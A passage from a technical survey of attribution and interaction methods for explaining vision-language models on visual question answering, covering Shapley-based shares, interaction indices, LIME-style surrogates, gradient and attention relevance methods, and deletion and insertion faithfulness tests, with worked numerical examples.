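Because the values share a scale, they can be totalled for each input. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, used such totals to measure how much a model relies on the image and how much on the text. Their units are text tokens and square image patches. They replace a hidden token with a mask token and set the pixels of a hidden patch to zero. For p units they sample 2p + 1 masks, or 85 for 42 units. They then add up the absolute Shapley values for each input:

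text share = Σ|φ| over text tokens / Σ|φ| over all units

The image share is the remainder. The paper's formula for a single Shapley value omits the division by n, which would make every value n times too large. The error doesn't affect the shares, because the extra factor cancels between the numerator and denominator.

They tested LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF. ALBEF encodes image and text separately, as CLIP does, and then combines them in cross-modal layers. Only LXMERT and one ALBEF version had a classifier for VQA answers.

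| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Text share | Image share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT on VQA 2.0 | 72.5% | 51.5% | 48.5% |
| LXMERT on GQA | 60.3% | 57.8% | 42.2% |
| ALBEF on VQA 2.0 | 76.0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Shares for individual examples had a standard deviation of about 12 points across the experiments. LXMERT's text share was lower, at 45.7%, when it judged whether a picture matched a caption built from a VQA question and its answer. Parcalabescu and Frank suspect that training on VQA makes the model rely more on text, in line with the task's known language bias. They left generative models such as LLaVA to later work.

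A model can have an even split between image and text without combining them. With one region and one word, the text share is 50% whether the answer needs both units, needs only one of them, no matter which, or gets half its score from each. LXMERT's 51.5% is consistent with all three cases. LXMERT also loses 30 points of accuracy when EMAP removes interactions between image and question, which is much better evidence that it combined them.

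Taking absolute values also makes the shares depend on how finely the researcher divides each input. Suppose two image patches have values of +3 and −1, and two words have +1 each. The image and the question both raise the score by 2, but the absolute totals are 4 and 2, so the text share is 33%. If one large patch replaced the two small ones and their effects added up, its value would be +2 and the text share would rise to 50%. Parcalabescu and Frank limit this problem by matching the number of patches to the length of the text, which gave 16 patches for most examples.

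Sampling can also distort the shares. A unit whose effects cancel out over all orders will usually still get a small positive or negative estimate from a few dozen masks, and the absolute value of that estimate counts towards the total. Parcalabescu and Frank report that the number of masks has very little effect on averages over a dataset, but they used ten times as many to examine single examples.

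### Why a share says nothing about correctness

The calculation does not use the correct answer. Parcalabescu and Frank intended this because accuracy-based measures, which compare accuracy with and without the image, fail when the model is wrong. If LXMERT answers "wood" for the glass table with the image and also answers wrongly without it, the difference is zero, even though the model may have relied heavily on the wrong object in the image.

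LXMERT's accuracy on VQA fell to 31% when the image was deleted and to 8% when the question was deleted. The difference mostly reflects the task, since only the question indicates what type of answer is needed. The Perceptual Score, an earlier measure that swaps in a random image or question, gave LXMERT 32.5 points for the image and 41.6 for the text. These scores suggest that the model relies more on text, whereas the Shapley shares are nearly equal.

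Tests on captions show that a model's text share can look normal even when its answers are wrong. In one test, models had to score a true caption above one with a wrong number. When the true captions contained large numbers and the false ones small numbers, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 69.2% to 42.6%, while its text share moved only from 47.3% to 46.4%. In another test, the ALBEF version trained for VQA accepted almost every true caption but also every false one, yet its text share for the true captions was 64.1%, which is within the normal range.

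The shares also discard the direction of an effect. When a false caption mentioned a keyboard, that word raised the match score in CLIP and LXMERT and lowered it in ALBEF. Lowering it was correct, although ALBEF still accepted the caption. The word added to the text share in all three models. A high image share for the glass table could similarly come from the table, from the bottle, or from a region that counted against "glass". Telling these apart requires the individual signed values.

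### The Shapley interaction index

To distinguish synergy from redundancy, a method has to mask the two units separately and together. The Shapley interaction index does this for a pair of units i and j, against every possible background S of other visible units:

Φᵢⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · [ v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S) ]

The second bracket is the same four-term difference that separated the cases in the LIME section. The fraction gives every size of background the same total weight. With two units, the only possible background is the empty set and the fraction is 1, so the index equals the four-term difference.

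| What the answer needs | Shapley values of region and word | Interaction index | InterSHAP's interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units (synergy) | 0.5 and 0.5 | +1 | 100% |
| Either unit (redundancy) | 0.5 and 0.5 | −1 | 33% |
| Each unit adds half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0% |

The index also applies to pairs within one input. If any one of the three glass objects in the photograph is enough for the model to answer "glass", each pair of objects gets −0.5. If the answer requires all three, each pair gets +0.5. LIME gives every object a weight of 0.25 in both cases.

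A negative value can still mean either that the word and the region are redundant or that the word turns the region into evidence against the answer. The index is also an average, so it can be near zero for a pair that is synergistic against some backgrounds and redundant against others.

Published versions of the index differ by a factor of two. Ky and colleagues use the formula above. Wenderoth and colleagues put an extra 2 in the denominator because they list each pair twice, as ij and as ji, so their index gives +0.5 and −0.5 in the two-unit case. *MultiSHAP* includes the extra 2 in its definition but not in the estimator that computes the values. The signs agree in every version, but comparing sizes across papers requires checking which version each paper used.

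### InterSHAP: whole inputs

InterSHAP, the measure from Wenderoth and colleagues, applies the index to the whole image and the whole question, and reports interactions as a percentage of the model's total behaviour. With two inputs there are only four cases to run: both visible, image only, question only and neither. It therefore needs far less computation than the other interaction methods for VQA.

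In the last column of the table above, the region is the whole image and the word is the whole question. Under redundancy, each input has a Shapley value of 0.5 and an interaction of −0.5. Wenderoth and colleagues subtract the interaction from the Shapley value to get the input's own effect, which is 1. They then take absolute values, so the interactions total 1 out of 3, or 33%. This removes the sign, so you can't tell from the percentage whether the network needed both inputs or the inputs were redundant. On their synthetic data, the interaction share was 38.6% for a network trained on redundant inputs.

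To score a whole dataset, Wenderoth and colleagues average the signed values before taking absolute values. If half the questions in a test set showed pure synergy and the other half pure redundancy, the interactions would cancel and InterSHAP would be 0%, whereas averaging each question's percentage would give 67%. They recommend the dataset version for overall scores, partly because masking errors average out. Reporting both would be sensible for VQA, however, because some questions are answerable from language and others are not.

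The original tests of InterSHAP used small networks with synthetic and medical data, not VQA. Later papers have applied it elsewhere. *InfMasking* (2026), for example, uses it to check whether a training method makes models combine their inputs more. It reports that the InterSHAP score rose from 0.25% to 8.91% on one benchmark and from 3.81% to 6.73% on another. Because the score omits the signs of the interactions, these increases could reflect more synergy, more redundancy or a mixture.

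*Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) keeps the sign of the interaction values and interprets negative ones as redundancy. It explains the logarithm of a patient's predicted risk because the risk itself is an exponential, which would create interactions that the network had not learned. VQA researchers face the same issue when choosing whether to explain a logit or a probability. In the paper's worked example, the score is 1.05 with both inputs, 0.4 and 0.6 with each alone, and 0 with neither. The paper puts the interaction at 2.4%, but it would be 4.8% under Wenderoth and colleagues' definition, which counts the pair twice.

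### MultiSHAP: every patch with every word

*MultiSHAP* computes the index for each pair of one image patch and one text token, giving a separate image map for every word. For the table question, the map for "table" could show whether the word interacted with the patches showing the table or the bottle. The paper applies the method to ViLT on VQA 2.0, with 49 patches, and to CLIP on matching images with captions. The method needs only the model's scores, so it also works on closed models that return them.

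The number of model runs grows with the number of word-patch pairs. Six words and 49 patches make 294 pairs. The algorithm draws a random set of visible units, finds the pairs in which both members are hidden, and runs the model three more times for each of those pairs. A random set hides both members of about a quarter of the pairs, so 128 sets require about 28,000 runs. The paper reports laptop run times of 70 seconds per example with 128 sets and 17.5 seconds with 32.

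The algorithm as printed draws every set of units with equal probability, which gives the related Banzhaf interaction index. The Shapley index requires every set size to be equally likely, which makes nearly empty and nearly full inputs far more common. The text mentions sampling by size, and if the software does this properly, the result is the Shapley index. Both indices give +1 and −1 in the two-unit case, but they can differ when there are more units.

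In one example, ViLT answers "orange" to the question "What color is the top of the bottle?", but the cap is white. The map shows strong positive interactions with colourful objects lower down in the refrigerator, and the paper concludes that they caused the mistake. That makes sense if the target score was the logit of "orange". But the paper first describes the target as the predicted answer and then, in its formula, as the correct one. If the map was computed for "white", those objects raised the score of the right answer and can't account for the wrong one.

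In another example, ViLT correctly answers "no" to "Are both dogs white?" The interactions are mostly negative, especially around the white dog. The paper suggests that the model filtered out misleading evidence. Redundancy would produce the same pattern. Masking the white dog while asking a few different questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

The paper also reports, for each map, the positive interactions as a share of the total absolute value of all interactions. This share averaged 0.515 for ViLT on VQA 2.0 and 0.558 for CLIP on one set of captions. Random numbers symmetric around zero would give about 0.5, so the VQA average is weak evidence that ViLT's interactions were mainly synergistic. Running the method on an untrained network would show what share to expect when a model has learned no interactions.

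### FIxLIP: pairs within and across inputs

In 2025, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, introduced FIxLIP, which chooses the Banzhaf approach deliberately. It extends LIME's weighted sum with a term for every pair of units:

g(z) = e₀ + Σ eᵢzᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ

The pairs include two regions, two words, or a region and a word. The fit uses least squares on random masks that keep each unit visible with probability p. At p = 0.7, a mask hides about 13 of 42 units on average, compared with 21 at p = 0.5, so the model's inputs are more like those it was trained on.

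With one region and one word, this surrogate fits all four scores exactly. Under synergy, the single-unit weights are 0 and the pair's weight is 1, while under redundancy they are 1 each and −1. Multiplying each pair's weight by p and adding the result to both members' single-unit weights gives one score per unit, which is p under synergy and 1 − p under redundancy. These scores are identical at p = 0.5, as with Shapley values, but at p = 0.7 they are 0.7 and 0.3. Lighter masking therefore makes even a simple ranking of regions and words somewhat sensitive to the difference between synergy and redundancy.

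Baniecki and colleagues explain the similarity scores of CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP-2, which all have separate encoders for image and text. This lets them encode each masked image and each masked text once, then score every combination with little extra computation. About 1,450 of each yield 2.1 million scores, roughly the number used in their experiments. This made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. LXMERT would gain much less, as with EMAP.

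The number of pairs is still a problem for larger inputs. A version of CLIP with 196 patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs. The default for such inputs is to compute single-unit scores first and keep only the pairs among the 72 highest-scoring units, which leaves 2,556. Two units that matter only in combination could be dropped at that stage, since each may have a low score on its own.

To check the interactions, Baniecki and colleagues combined four pictures into one image and named the objects in the text. They measured how much of the total interaction had the expected sign, positive between a word and its own picture and negative elsewhere. With all four objects named, FIxLIP at p = 0.7 scored 0.85, ordinary Shapley values 0.37, and random scores 0.25. Shapley values could hardly do well here, because they give a patch the same score for every word. The expected signs are a human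 assumption about how CLIP ought to work, so the test measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

Another interaction method, exCLIP, reached 0.92 on this test, better than FIxLIP, but was poor at finding which units raised or lowered the similarity when masked. Baniecki and colleagues think this weakness arises because exCLIP estimates only interactions between an image unit and a text unit. It has no terms for single units or for pairs within one input, which also contribute to the similarity score.

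None of this shows how FIxLIP would perform on VQA with a generative model. Ky and colleagues left it and MultiSHAP out of their tests on LLaVA, Qwen and InternVL because the computation needed for the exact calculation doubles with every added token. Both methods use sampling to avoid the exact calculation, so they could still be run on such models, particularly with a few large regions instead of hundreds of patches. But FIxLIP would lose its main shortcut because a language model processes the image and question tokens together.

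### LEMON: one linear fit with a group for each input

LEMON, which Qin and colleagues published in February 2026, uses a linear surrogate like LIME's and doesn't model pairs. It is meant to score whole inputs and their units in a single fit, with far fewer model runs than sampling Shapley values or interactions. Each mask covers the regions and the words together, and Qin and colleagues drew 800 masks per explanation for VQA.

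LIME's usual distance depends only on the total share of hidden units. With 36 regions and six words, hiding the whole question then counts the same as hiding six regions. LEMON computes a distance for each input separately. Let dₘ(z) be the share of input m's units that the mask z hides. The total distance and the weight of the mask are

D(z) = Σ αₘ · dₘ(z) / IQRₘ

π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

IQRₘ is the interquartile range of dₘ over the sampled masks. Without dividing by it, hiding one of six words would add six times as much to the distance as hiding one of 36 regions. If each unit is hidden with probability 1/2, the division reduces that ratio to about two. The α's are equal by default. σ is the median distance, so a typical mask gets a weight of about 0.37 whatever the number of units. This avoids LIME's problem with a fixed kernel width, but a typical mask still hides about half of the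 input.

LEMON then finds the intercept β₀ and the weights β that minimise

(1/2N) Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − zᵢ·β)² + λ(1 − ρ) Σ τₘ‖βₘ‖₂ + λρ Σ|βⱼ|

The first term is the weighted squared error over the N masks, where yᵢ is the target score for mask zᵢ. The middle term is the group penalty, where ‖βₘ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of input m's squared weights. Because of the square root, this penalty can set all of an input's weights to zero at once when its units together improve the fit too little to offset the penalty. The last term is the lasso penalty on individual units. Statisticians call this combination of penalties the sparse group lasso.

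λ sets the overall strength of the penalties and ρ the balance between them. In the VQA experiments ρ was 0.9, so most of the pressure was on individual units. τₘ grows with the square root of the number of units, which stops an input from surviving merely because it has many of them. After the fit, an optional ridge regression on the selected units corrects the shrinkage that the penalties cause.

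Before fitting, LEMON rescales the mask columns so that the weights are comparable. A unit's importance is then the absolute value of its weight, and an input's importance is ‖βₘ‖₂, the L2 norm of its units' weights. For a clinical model, Qin and colleagues instead report each input's share of the total absolute weight. If four image regions each have a weight of 1 and one word has a weight of 2, the image and the text both have an importance of 2 by LEMON's measure, but the image has 67% of the total absolute weight. Papers that compare inputs therefore need to state which measure they used.

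The clinical model takes chest X-rays, a short text and vital signs as input. Across 24 findings, the average shares were 68% for the image, 26% for the text and 6% for the vital signs. In one case the model predicted edema, a build-up of fluid, and almost all the text weight fell on the word "edema" in the clinical notes. An image map alone would not have shown that the condition was already named in the notes.

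LEMON has no interaction term. With one region and one word, it gives each half of the total importance, whether the answer needs both or either is enough. The input contributions that Qin and colleagues say LEMON disentangles are different from the unimodal contributions that EMAP and DIME isolate. If the answer "glass" depends entirely on combining the table region with the word "table", LEMON divides that combined effect between the image and the question.

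A researcher could add a term for every region-word pair, as FIxLIP does. With 36 regions and six words, that would add 216 weights, so the researcher would have to estimate 259 numbers instead of 43 from the 800 masks.

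## Gradient and attention methods that read the transformer's internals

LEMON needs 800 model runs because it uses only masked inputs and their scores. A researcher who has the network's weights can instead use backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. One forward pass produces the target score, and one backward pass gives the rate at which that score would change with each number in the input and in every layer. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) reports two forward passes and one backward pass for a version that saves memory by recomputing intermediate results. Masking LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens one at a time takes 576 runs, not counting any for the question's tokens.

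These methods score every patch and token without first grouping pixels into superpixels, but they don't work on a closed model that returns only text or scores.

### Input times gradient and integrated gradients

The simplest method multiplies each input by its gradient:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

A word or patch enters the transformer as a vector, so the researcher sums these products over the vector's components to get one score.

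The gradient describes only very small changes to the actual input. Integrated gradients, described briefly in the LIME section, averages it along the path from a baseline x′, such as a black image and a row of mask tokens, to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The LIME section's example of one region and one word shows the difference. Now r and w vary smoothly from 0 (masked) to 1 (visible), and the formulas in the second column give the same four scores as before for each case.

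| What the answer needs | Target score | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both units (synergy) | r·w | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Either unit (redundancy) | r + w − r·w | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Each unit adds half | (r + w)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Input times gradient gives the same weights here as LIME does when it masks one input at a time, and integrated gradients gives the Shapley values. Like Shapley values, the attributions from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the scores for the input and the baseline. Neither method has a term for the combination of region and word.

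With a black baseline, a black object gets no credit for the answer "black", just as in LIME when the fill colour is black. The path from the baseline to the input also passes through points that were not in the training data, including vectors halfway between "table" and a mask token, which do not correspond to any word.

Both methods produce noisy maps on large transformers. Achtibat et al. and Ky et al. attribute this to gradient shattering, in which the gradient changes erratically between nearly identical inputs. SmoothGrad is meant to reduce this by averaging the gradient over several noisy copies of the input.

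### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM comes from convolutional image classifiers, whose layers output a grid of positions with many feature channels at each one. It gives each channel k a weight αₖ, which is the gradient of the target score with respect to that channel, averaged over the grid. The map is then

ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

where Aₖ holds the channel's values across the grid and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A region that lowered the score of "glass" therefore looks the same as one that had no effect. Averaging the gradient can also hide an important channel. If a channel raises the score at the table and lowers it equally at the bottle, its weight is zero.

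Researchers have adapted Grad-CAM to transformers in at least two ways. One treats the last attention layer's heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) as the channels. The other arranges the image tokens' vectors into a grid and uses the vectors' components as the channels. Two papers that report results for "Grad-CAM" may therefore have tested different methods.

### From attention rollout to relevance updates

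An attention layer computes a matrix of weights A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), where the rows of Q and K are query and key vectors computed from the tokens, and d is the dimension of each vector. Each row of A contains the weights used to update one token, with one weight for each token it attends to. The weights in a row sum to 1.

Plotting the last layer's weights ignores all earlier layers. Attention rollout includes them by averaging the heads in each layer and multiplying the matrices:

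R = (A_L + I) · … · (A₂ + I) · (A₁ + I)

The identity matrix I represents the residual connection, which adds each token's previous vector to the attention output. Implementations usually rescale the rows to sum to 1. If "table" has a weight of 0.6 on the table region in one layer, and the summary marker has a weight of 0.5 on "table" in the next, that path adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the region's score before rescaling.

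Rollout does not depend on the answer being explained, so it produces the same map for "glass" and "wood". It also adds up contributions that should cancel, because attention weights are never negative.

In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, addressed the first problem by weighting attention with its gradient:

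Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

∇A is the gradient of the target score with respect to each attention weight, ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative results with zero. Ā therefore differs for "glass" and "wood".

The method then keeps track of four relevance matrices. Rᵗᵗ links question tokens to question tokens and Rⁱⁱ links regions to regions. Both start as identity matrices, because no token has yet received anything from another. Rᵗⁱ has a row for each question token and a column for each region, Rⁱᵗ is the reverse, and both start at zero. When the question tokens attend to each other, the updates are

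Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + Ā·Rᵗᵗ and Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + Ā·Rᵗⁱ

When the question tokens attend to the regions (cross-attention), they are

Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ·Ā·R̄ⁱⁱ and Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + Ā·Rⁱᵗ

The same rules apply to the image with t and i swapped. The bars mark a normalisation, which is needed because the gradients make the accumulated relevance very small compared with the 1s in the identity matrix. Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity, rescale each row to sum to 1 and add the identity back. The outer T means a transpose, which swaps rows and columns. If "table" has already passed some of its content to "made", the transpose lets the regions that "made" attends to count for "table" as well.

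In a small invented case, the question tokens are the summary marker and "table", and no earlier layer has mixed anything, so R̄ᵗᵗ and R̄ⁱⁱ are both identity matrices. A cross-attention layer has these gradient-weighted values:

| Ā for cross-attention | Table region | Bottle region |
|---|---|---|
| Summary marker | 0 | 0.1 |
| "table" | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Rᵗⁱ was zero, so it now equals this matrix. In the next layer the question tokens attend to each other, and the only non-zero entry of Ā is 0.5, from "table" to the summary marker. The marker's row becomes (0, 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.1) = (0.3, 0.15).

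| Rᵗⁱ after both layers | Table region | Bottle region |
|---|---|---|
| Summary marker | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| "table" | 0.6 | 0.1 |

LXMERT's classifier takes the summary marker as its input, so the marker's row gives the explanation. The table region scores twice as high as the bottle region, although the marker received nothing directly from the table region. The marker's row of Rᵗᵗ is (1, 0.5), so the word "table" scores 0.5.

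The final map doesn't show that the table region's relevance came through the word "table". It would look the same if the marker had attended directly to the region with a weight of 0.3, so it can't separate unimodal contributions from cross-modal interactions. The method also discards evidence against an answer, so for the earlier question about bad breath, it would show only the minority of units that supported "yes".

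*LVLM-Interpret* (2024) adapts these relevance maps to LLaVA by carrying the scores back through the language model and the vision encoder. A language model that places image and question tokens in one sequence has no separate cross-attention, so the first self-attention update is enough.

### AttnLRP: sending the score back layer by layer

The relevance updates use only the attention layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) covers the whole network. It starts with the target score at the output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes its guiding principle as conservation, which means that the contributions in every layer add up to the logit being explained. In a linear layer with outputs zⱼ = ΣᵢWⱼᵢxᵢ, each input gets relevance in proportion to its term in the sum:

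Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ Wⱼᵢxᵢ / (zⱼ + ε) ] · Rⱼ

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Relevance passes unchanged through an activation function that acts on one number at a time. Early versions for transformers were incomplete, and some omitted the feed-forward blocks between the attention layers.

Achtibat and colleagues derive rules for the operations that the standard ones don't handle well.

| Operation | What AttnLRP does with the relevance |
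|---|---|
| Attention weights times value vectors, Oⱼₚ = ΣᵢAⱼᵢVᵢₚ | Gives the weight Aⱼᵢ the amount Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚRⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε), and gives the values an equal total |
| Softmax, s = softmax(x) | Gives input i the amount xᵢ(Rᵢ − sᵢΣⱼRⱼ), where the R's inside the bracket belong to the outputs |
| Normalisation layers | Passes it on unchanged |

The value vectors V hold the content that attention mixes. Suppose a question token attends to the table region with weight 0.6 and to the bottle with weight 0.4, and their values are 5 and 2.5. The output is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 4. If the output's relevance is also 4, the table's term receives 3 and the bottle's receives 1. Half of the table's 3 passes back through the value vector to the region. The other half goes to the attention weight, then through the softmax to the query and key that produced it, so the word "table" can get credit for directing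 attention to that region.

The equal split between weight and value is the Shapley value of a product with a baseline of zero. A region and a word that the answer needs together likewise get 0.5 each.

The ordinary gradient is inadequate for normalisation layers. These layers divide a vector by a measure of its own size, so doubling the vector barely changes the output. The products of inputs and gradients therefore add up to almost zero, however high the score is. Treating the divisor as a constant prevents this and gives the rule in the table. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes AttnLRP, which includes this and the other changes, as input times a modified gradient, computed in one backward pass. AttnLRP keeps negative attributions, unlike Grad-CAM and the relevance updates.

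The rules can give different explanations of the same calculation. If a network multiplies three numbers as (a·b)·c, the equal split gives half of the relevance to c and a quarter each to a and b. If it computes a·(b·c), a gets half, although the result is identical.

A unit's relevance may also differ from the drop in score when that unit is left out. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines this difference. For a product r·w with both units visible, each gets a relevance of 0.5, but leaving out either one lowers the score from 1 to 0. *Revisiting LRP* reports that existing versions of LRP for transformers violate conservation in practice because they ignore positional encoding, the part of the network that represents each token's position.

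Achtibat and colleagues found the ε-rule noisy in vision transformers and instead used the γ-rule for the linear layers, which gives more weight to positive contributions. An explanation that runs back through both LLaVA's language model and its image encoder therefore depends on which rule the researcher uses in each.

### Differentiating by a word and then by the image

None of the gradient and attention methods above isolates the interaction between a word and a region. The second-order gradient in *MultiViz*, mentioned in the DIME section, is designed to do this for a word x₁ and the pixels or regions x₂:

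∂²f / ∂x₁∂x₂

*MultiViz* calls second-order gradients "necessary and sufficient to recover cross-modal interactions". Its formal criterion for an interaction is that the squared mixed derivative, averaged over inputs, is greater than zero.

The claim is correct for that average when the score is smooth and the inputs cover its whole range. If the mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the effect of changing x₁ never depends on x₂, so the score is a sum of two separate functions. But a map for one photograph and one question uses the derivative at a single point, where it can be zero even though an interaction exists.

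A smooth score that needs both the region and the word illustrates this:

f(r, w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−20(r + w − 1.5)))

The score is almost exactly 1 when both units are visible and almost 0 otherwise, so the four-term difference from the LIME section is close to +1, which indicates strong synergy. With both units visible, however, the mixed derivative is about −0.018. It is small because the score is already so close to its maximum that small changes hardly affect it, and it has the wrong sign.

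Averaging over inputs doesn't help if the network has sharp corners. The function max(0, r + w − 1) also equals 1 only when both units are fully visible, but it consists of two flat pieces, so its mixed derivative is zero everywhere except along the corner, where it doesn't exist. This affects transformers less because softmax and the multiplication of queries and keys are smooth, but many image networks use functions with corners.

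The implementation of *MultiViz* can also miss interactions because it sums the components of a word vector's gradient into one number before differentiating by the image. Suppose the word vector has two components, a and b, and the score is (a − b)·r, where r represents an image region. The gradients with respect to a and b are r and −r, which sum to zero. The second derivative is therefore zero for every input, and the map is blank even though the word and the region interact.

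A non-zero result shows that a word and a region interact, because an additive score can't produce one, but a zero result doesn't rule out an interaction. The method also doesn't need a sample of other questions and pictures, so it takes much less computation than DIME and is easier to extend to three or more kinds of input.

### Answers of several tokens

Gradient methods need one number to differentiate, but a generative model computes a separate set of logits for each token of its answer. *From Redundancy to Relevance* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) presents LLaVA-CAM, which adds the scores of the answer's tokens into one target. It then arranges the image tokens at a chosen layer as a grid and computes a Grad-CAM map from them. It repeats this for several copies of the photograph with random noise added and averages the maps.

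The map may mostly show what influenced the wording, as with any whole-sentence score. Zhang and colleagues call the token scores probabilities in one sentence and logits in the next, but the sum of either doesn't measure how likely the whole reply is.

Token Activation Map, or TAM, makes a separate map for each token. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, start with the final vectors Fᵛ at the image positions and multiply them by the output layer's weights for the token t:

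Aₜ = (Fᵛ·wₜ)⁺

This takes no backward pass. It also doesn't need the attention weights, which fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't return.

Maps for related tokens tend to look alike. In an example from Li and colleagues, the map for "fork" also highlights the plate, because the answer mentioned the plate earlier. TAM therefore averages the maps of all earlier tokens, in the question as well as the answer, giving more weight to those most related to the current one. It subtracts this average, E, from the current map:

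refined map = (Aₜ − s·E)⁺

The scale s minimizes the squared difference between Aₜ and s·E. A filter then removes isolated bright spots.

Subtraction helps to locate a fork beside a plate, but in VQA it can remove the evidence for the answer. In an invented example, the map for "glass" is 4 at the table, 3 at the bottle and 3 at the wine glass. If "table" is the only related word in the question, and its map is 5, 1 and 0 at the same places, then s is about 0.88. The refined map before filtering is 0 at the table, 2.1 at the bottle and 3 at the wine glass. The formula subtracts the map for "table" whether the table is interference or a region the question refers to.

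Using TAM to explain why the model gave its answer has a more basic problem. In a decoder such as LLaVA's, the final vector at an image position affects only the prediction at that position, and the answer comes from the final vector at a different position. Replacing Fᵛ with random numbers would therefore change the map completely but leave the answer the same. The map shows where the image vectors match the word "glass", which may or may not be the patches the answer depended on. Li and colleagues deliberately test the maps for plausibility, by comparing them with object outlines.

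Long answers pose another difficulty because earlier words become inputs for later ones. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) used causal interventions on long answers and found that the image mattered mostly in an early part of the generated text, while later reasoning relied increasingly on the text. If the model writes "I see a transparent tabletop" and later concludes "glass", an explanation of the last word may assign most of the relevance to "transparent". A researcher would then have to explain "transparent" to trace the answer back to the image.

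Some designs also make it hard to map a token's score onto the image. LLaVA keeps one token per patch, but other models use a resampler, which condenses the patches into fewer tokens. *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) notes that tracing such a token back to a patch is difficult. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) raises the same concern about models with several image encoders or several resolutions.

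### The dispute over attention as an explanation

A token can receive a lot of attention and contribute almost nothing to the output, because the layer multiplies the attention weight by the token's value vector. Suppose a layer gives 0.9 of its attention to the system prompt (the standing instructions before the question), whose value is 0, and 0.1 to the table region, whose value is 40. The output is 4, all from the table. Since the weights in each row must sum to 1, the layer has to assign attention even when no token is useful.

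Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, where the system prompt received the most attention but carried the least meaning. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) likewise concludes that much of the attention computation in these models' decoders is redundant. Attention maps also leave out the changes that feed-forward blocks make to the tokens' vectors. LLaVA's image encoder mixes information between patches before the language model attends to them, so a patch that receives attention may carry information from elsewhere in the photograph.

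Gradient weighting partly addresses this objection. The gradient of the score with respect to an attention weight includes the value vector. If the score rises one for one with the output, the system prompt above would therefore get 0.9 × 0 = 0 and the table region 0.1 × 40 = 4. The result also depends on which answer the researcher chooses to explain. AttnLRP also includes the feed-forward blocks and keeps the sign of each contribution.

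But the gradient is computed as if each attention weight could change alone, when raising one weight must lower others. If the table and the bottle both have a value of 5, the output is 5 however the attention is divided between them. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, gradient weighting scores the table at 3 and the bottle at 2, and AttnLRP divides the output in the same proportion. As in the earlier redundancy case, the output would stay the same if the bottle disappeared and all the attention went to the table, but neither method detects this.

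Only changing the model's input or internal state can show whether an attended token mattered. Zhang and colleagues removed all the image tokens partway through the network. In LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers, removing them no longer affected accuracy from about layer 12 for science questions, layer 18 for questions about text in images, and layer 24 for questions about whether an object was present. Yet attention to the image rose sharply at layer 32, and they suggest that the model may use the image again before it answers. The removal experiment counts against this, since accuracy was the same without image tokens at that layer, although an average could hide a few answers that changed.

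## How faithfulness is tested

Researchers test an explanation's faithfulness by removing image regions and words in the order the explanation ranks them and recording how the target score changes. Zhang and colleagues similarly removed LLaVA's image tokens to find out whether the model still needed the picture.

Comparing a map with what a person would highlight measures only its plausibility, so *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed deletion and insertion, two tests that need no human judgement.

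### Deletion, insertion and AOPC

The deletion test starts from the full input and masks the highest-ranked units first. The insertion test starts from a fully masked input and restores the highest-ranked units first. Each gives a curve of the target score against k, the share of units masked or restored so far, and the usual summary is the area under it:

deletion area = ∫₀¹ f(top share k masked) dk

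insertion area = ∫₀¹ f(only top share k visible) dk

A good ranking should have a small deletion area, because the score falls early, and a large insertion area, because the score rises early.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, introduced a closely related measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). It averages the drop in the score over all the steps:

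AOPC = [1/(L + 1)] Σ [ f(x₀) − f(xₖ) ], for k = 0 to L

Here x₀ is the original input, xₖ is the input after k masking steps and L is the number of steps. A higher AOPC is better.

Suppose the photograph of the glass table has four regions, and the model gives "glass" a probability of 0.90. The table below shows five invented scores for each of two rankings.

| Order of masking | None masked | One | Two | Three | All four | Deletion area | AOPC |
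|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, bottle, wine glass, wall | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.50 |
| Wall, wine glass, bottle, table | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.20 |

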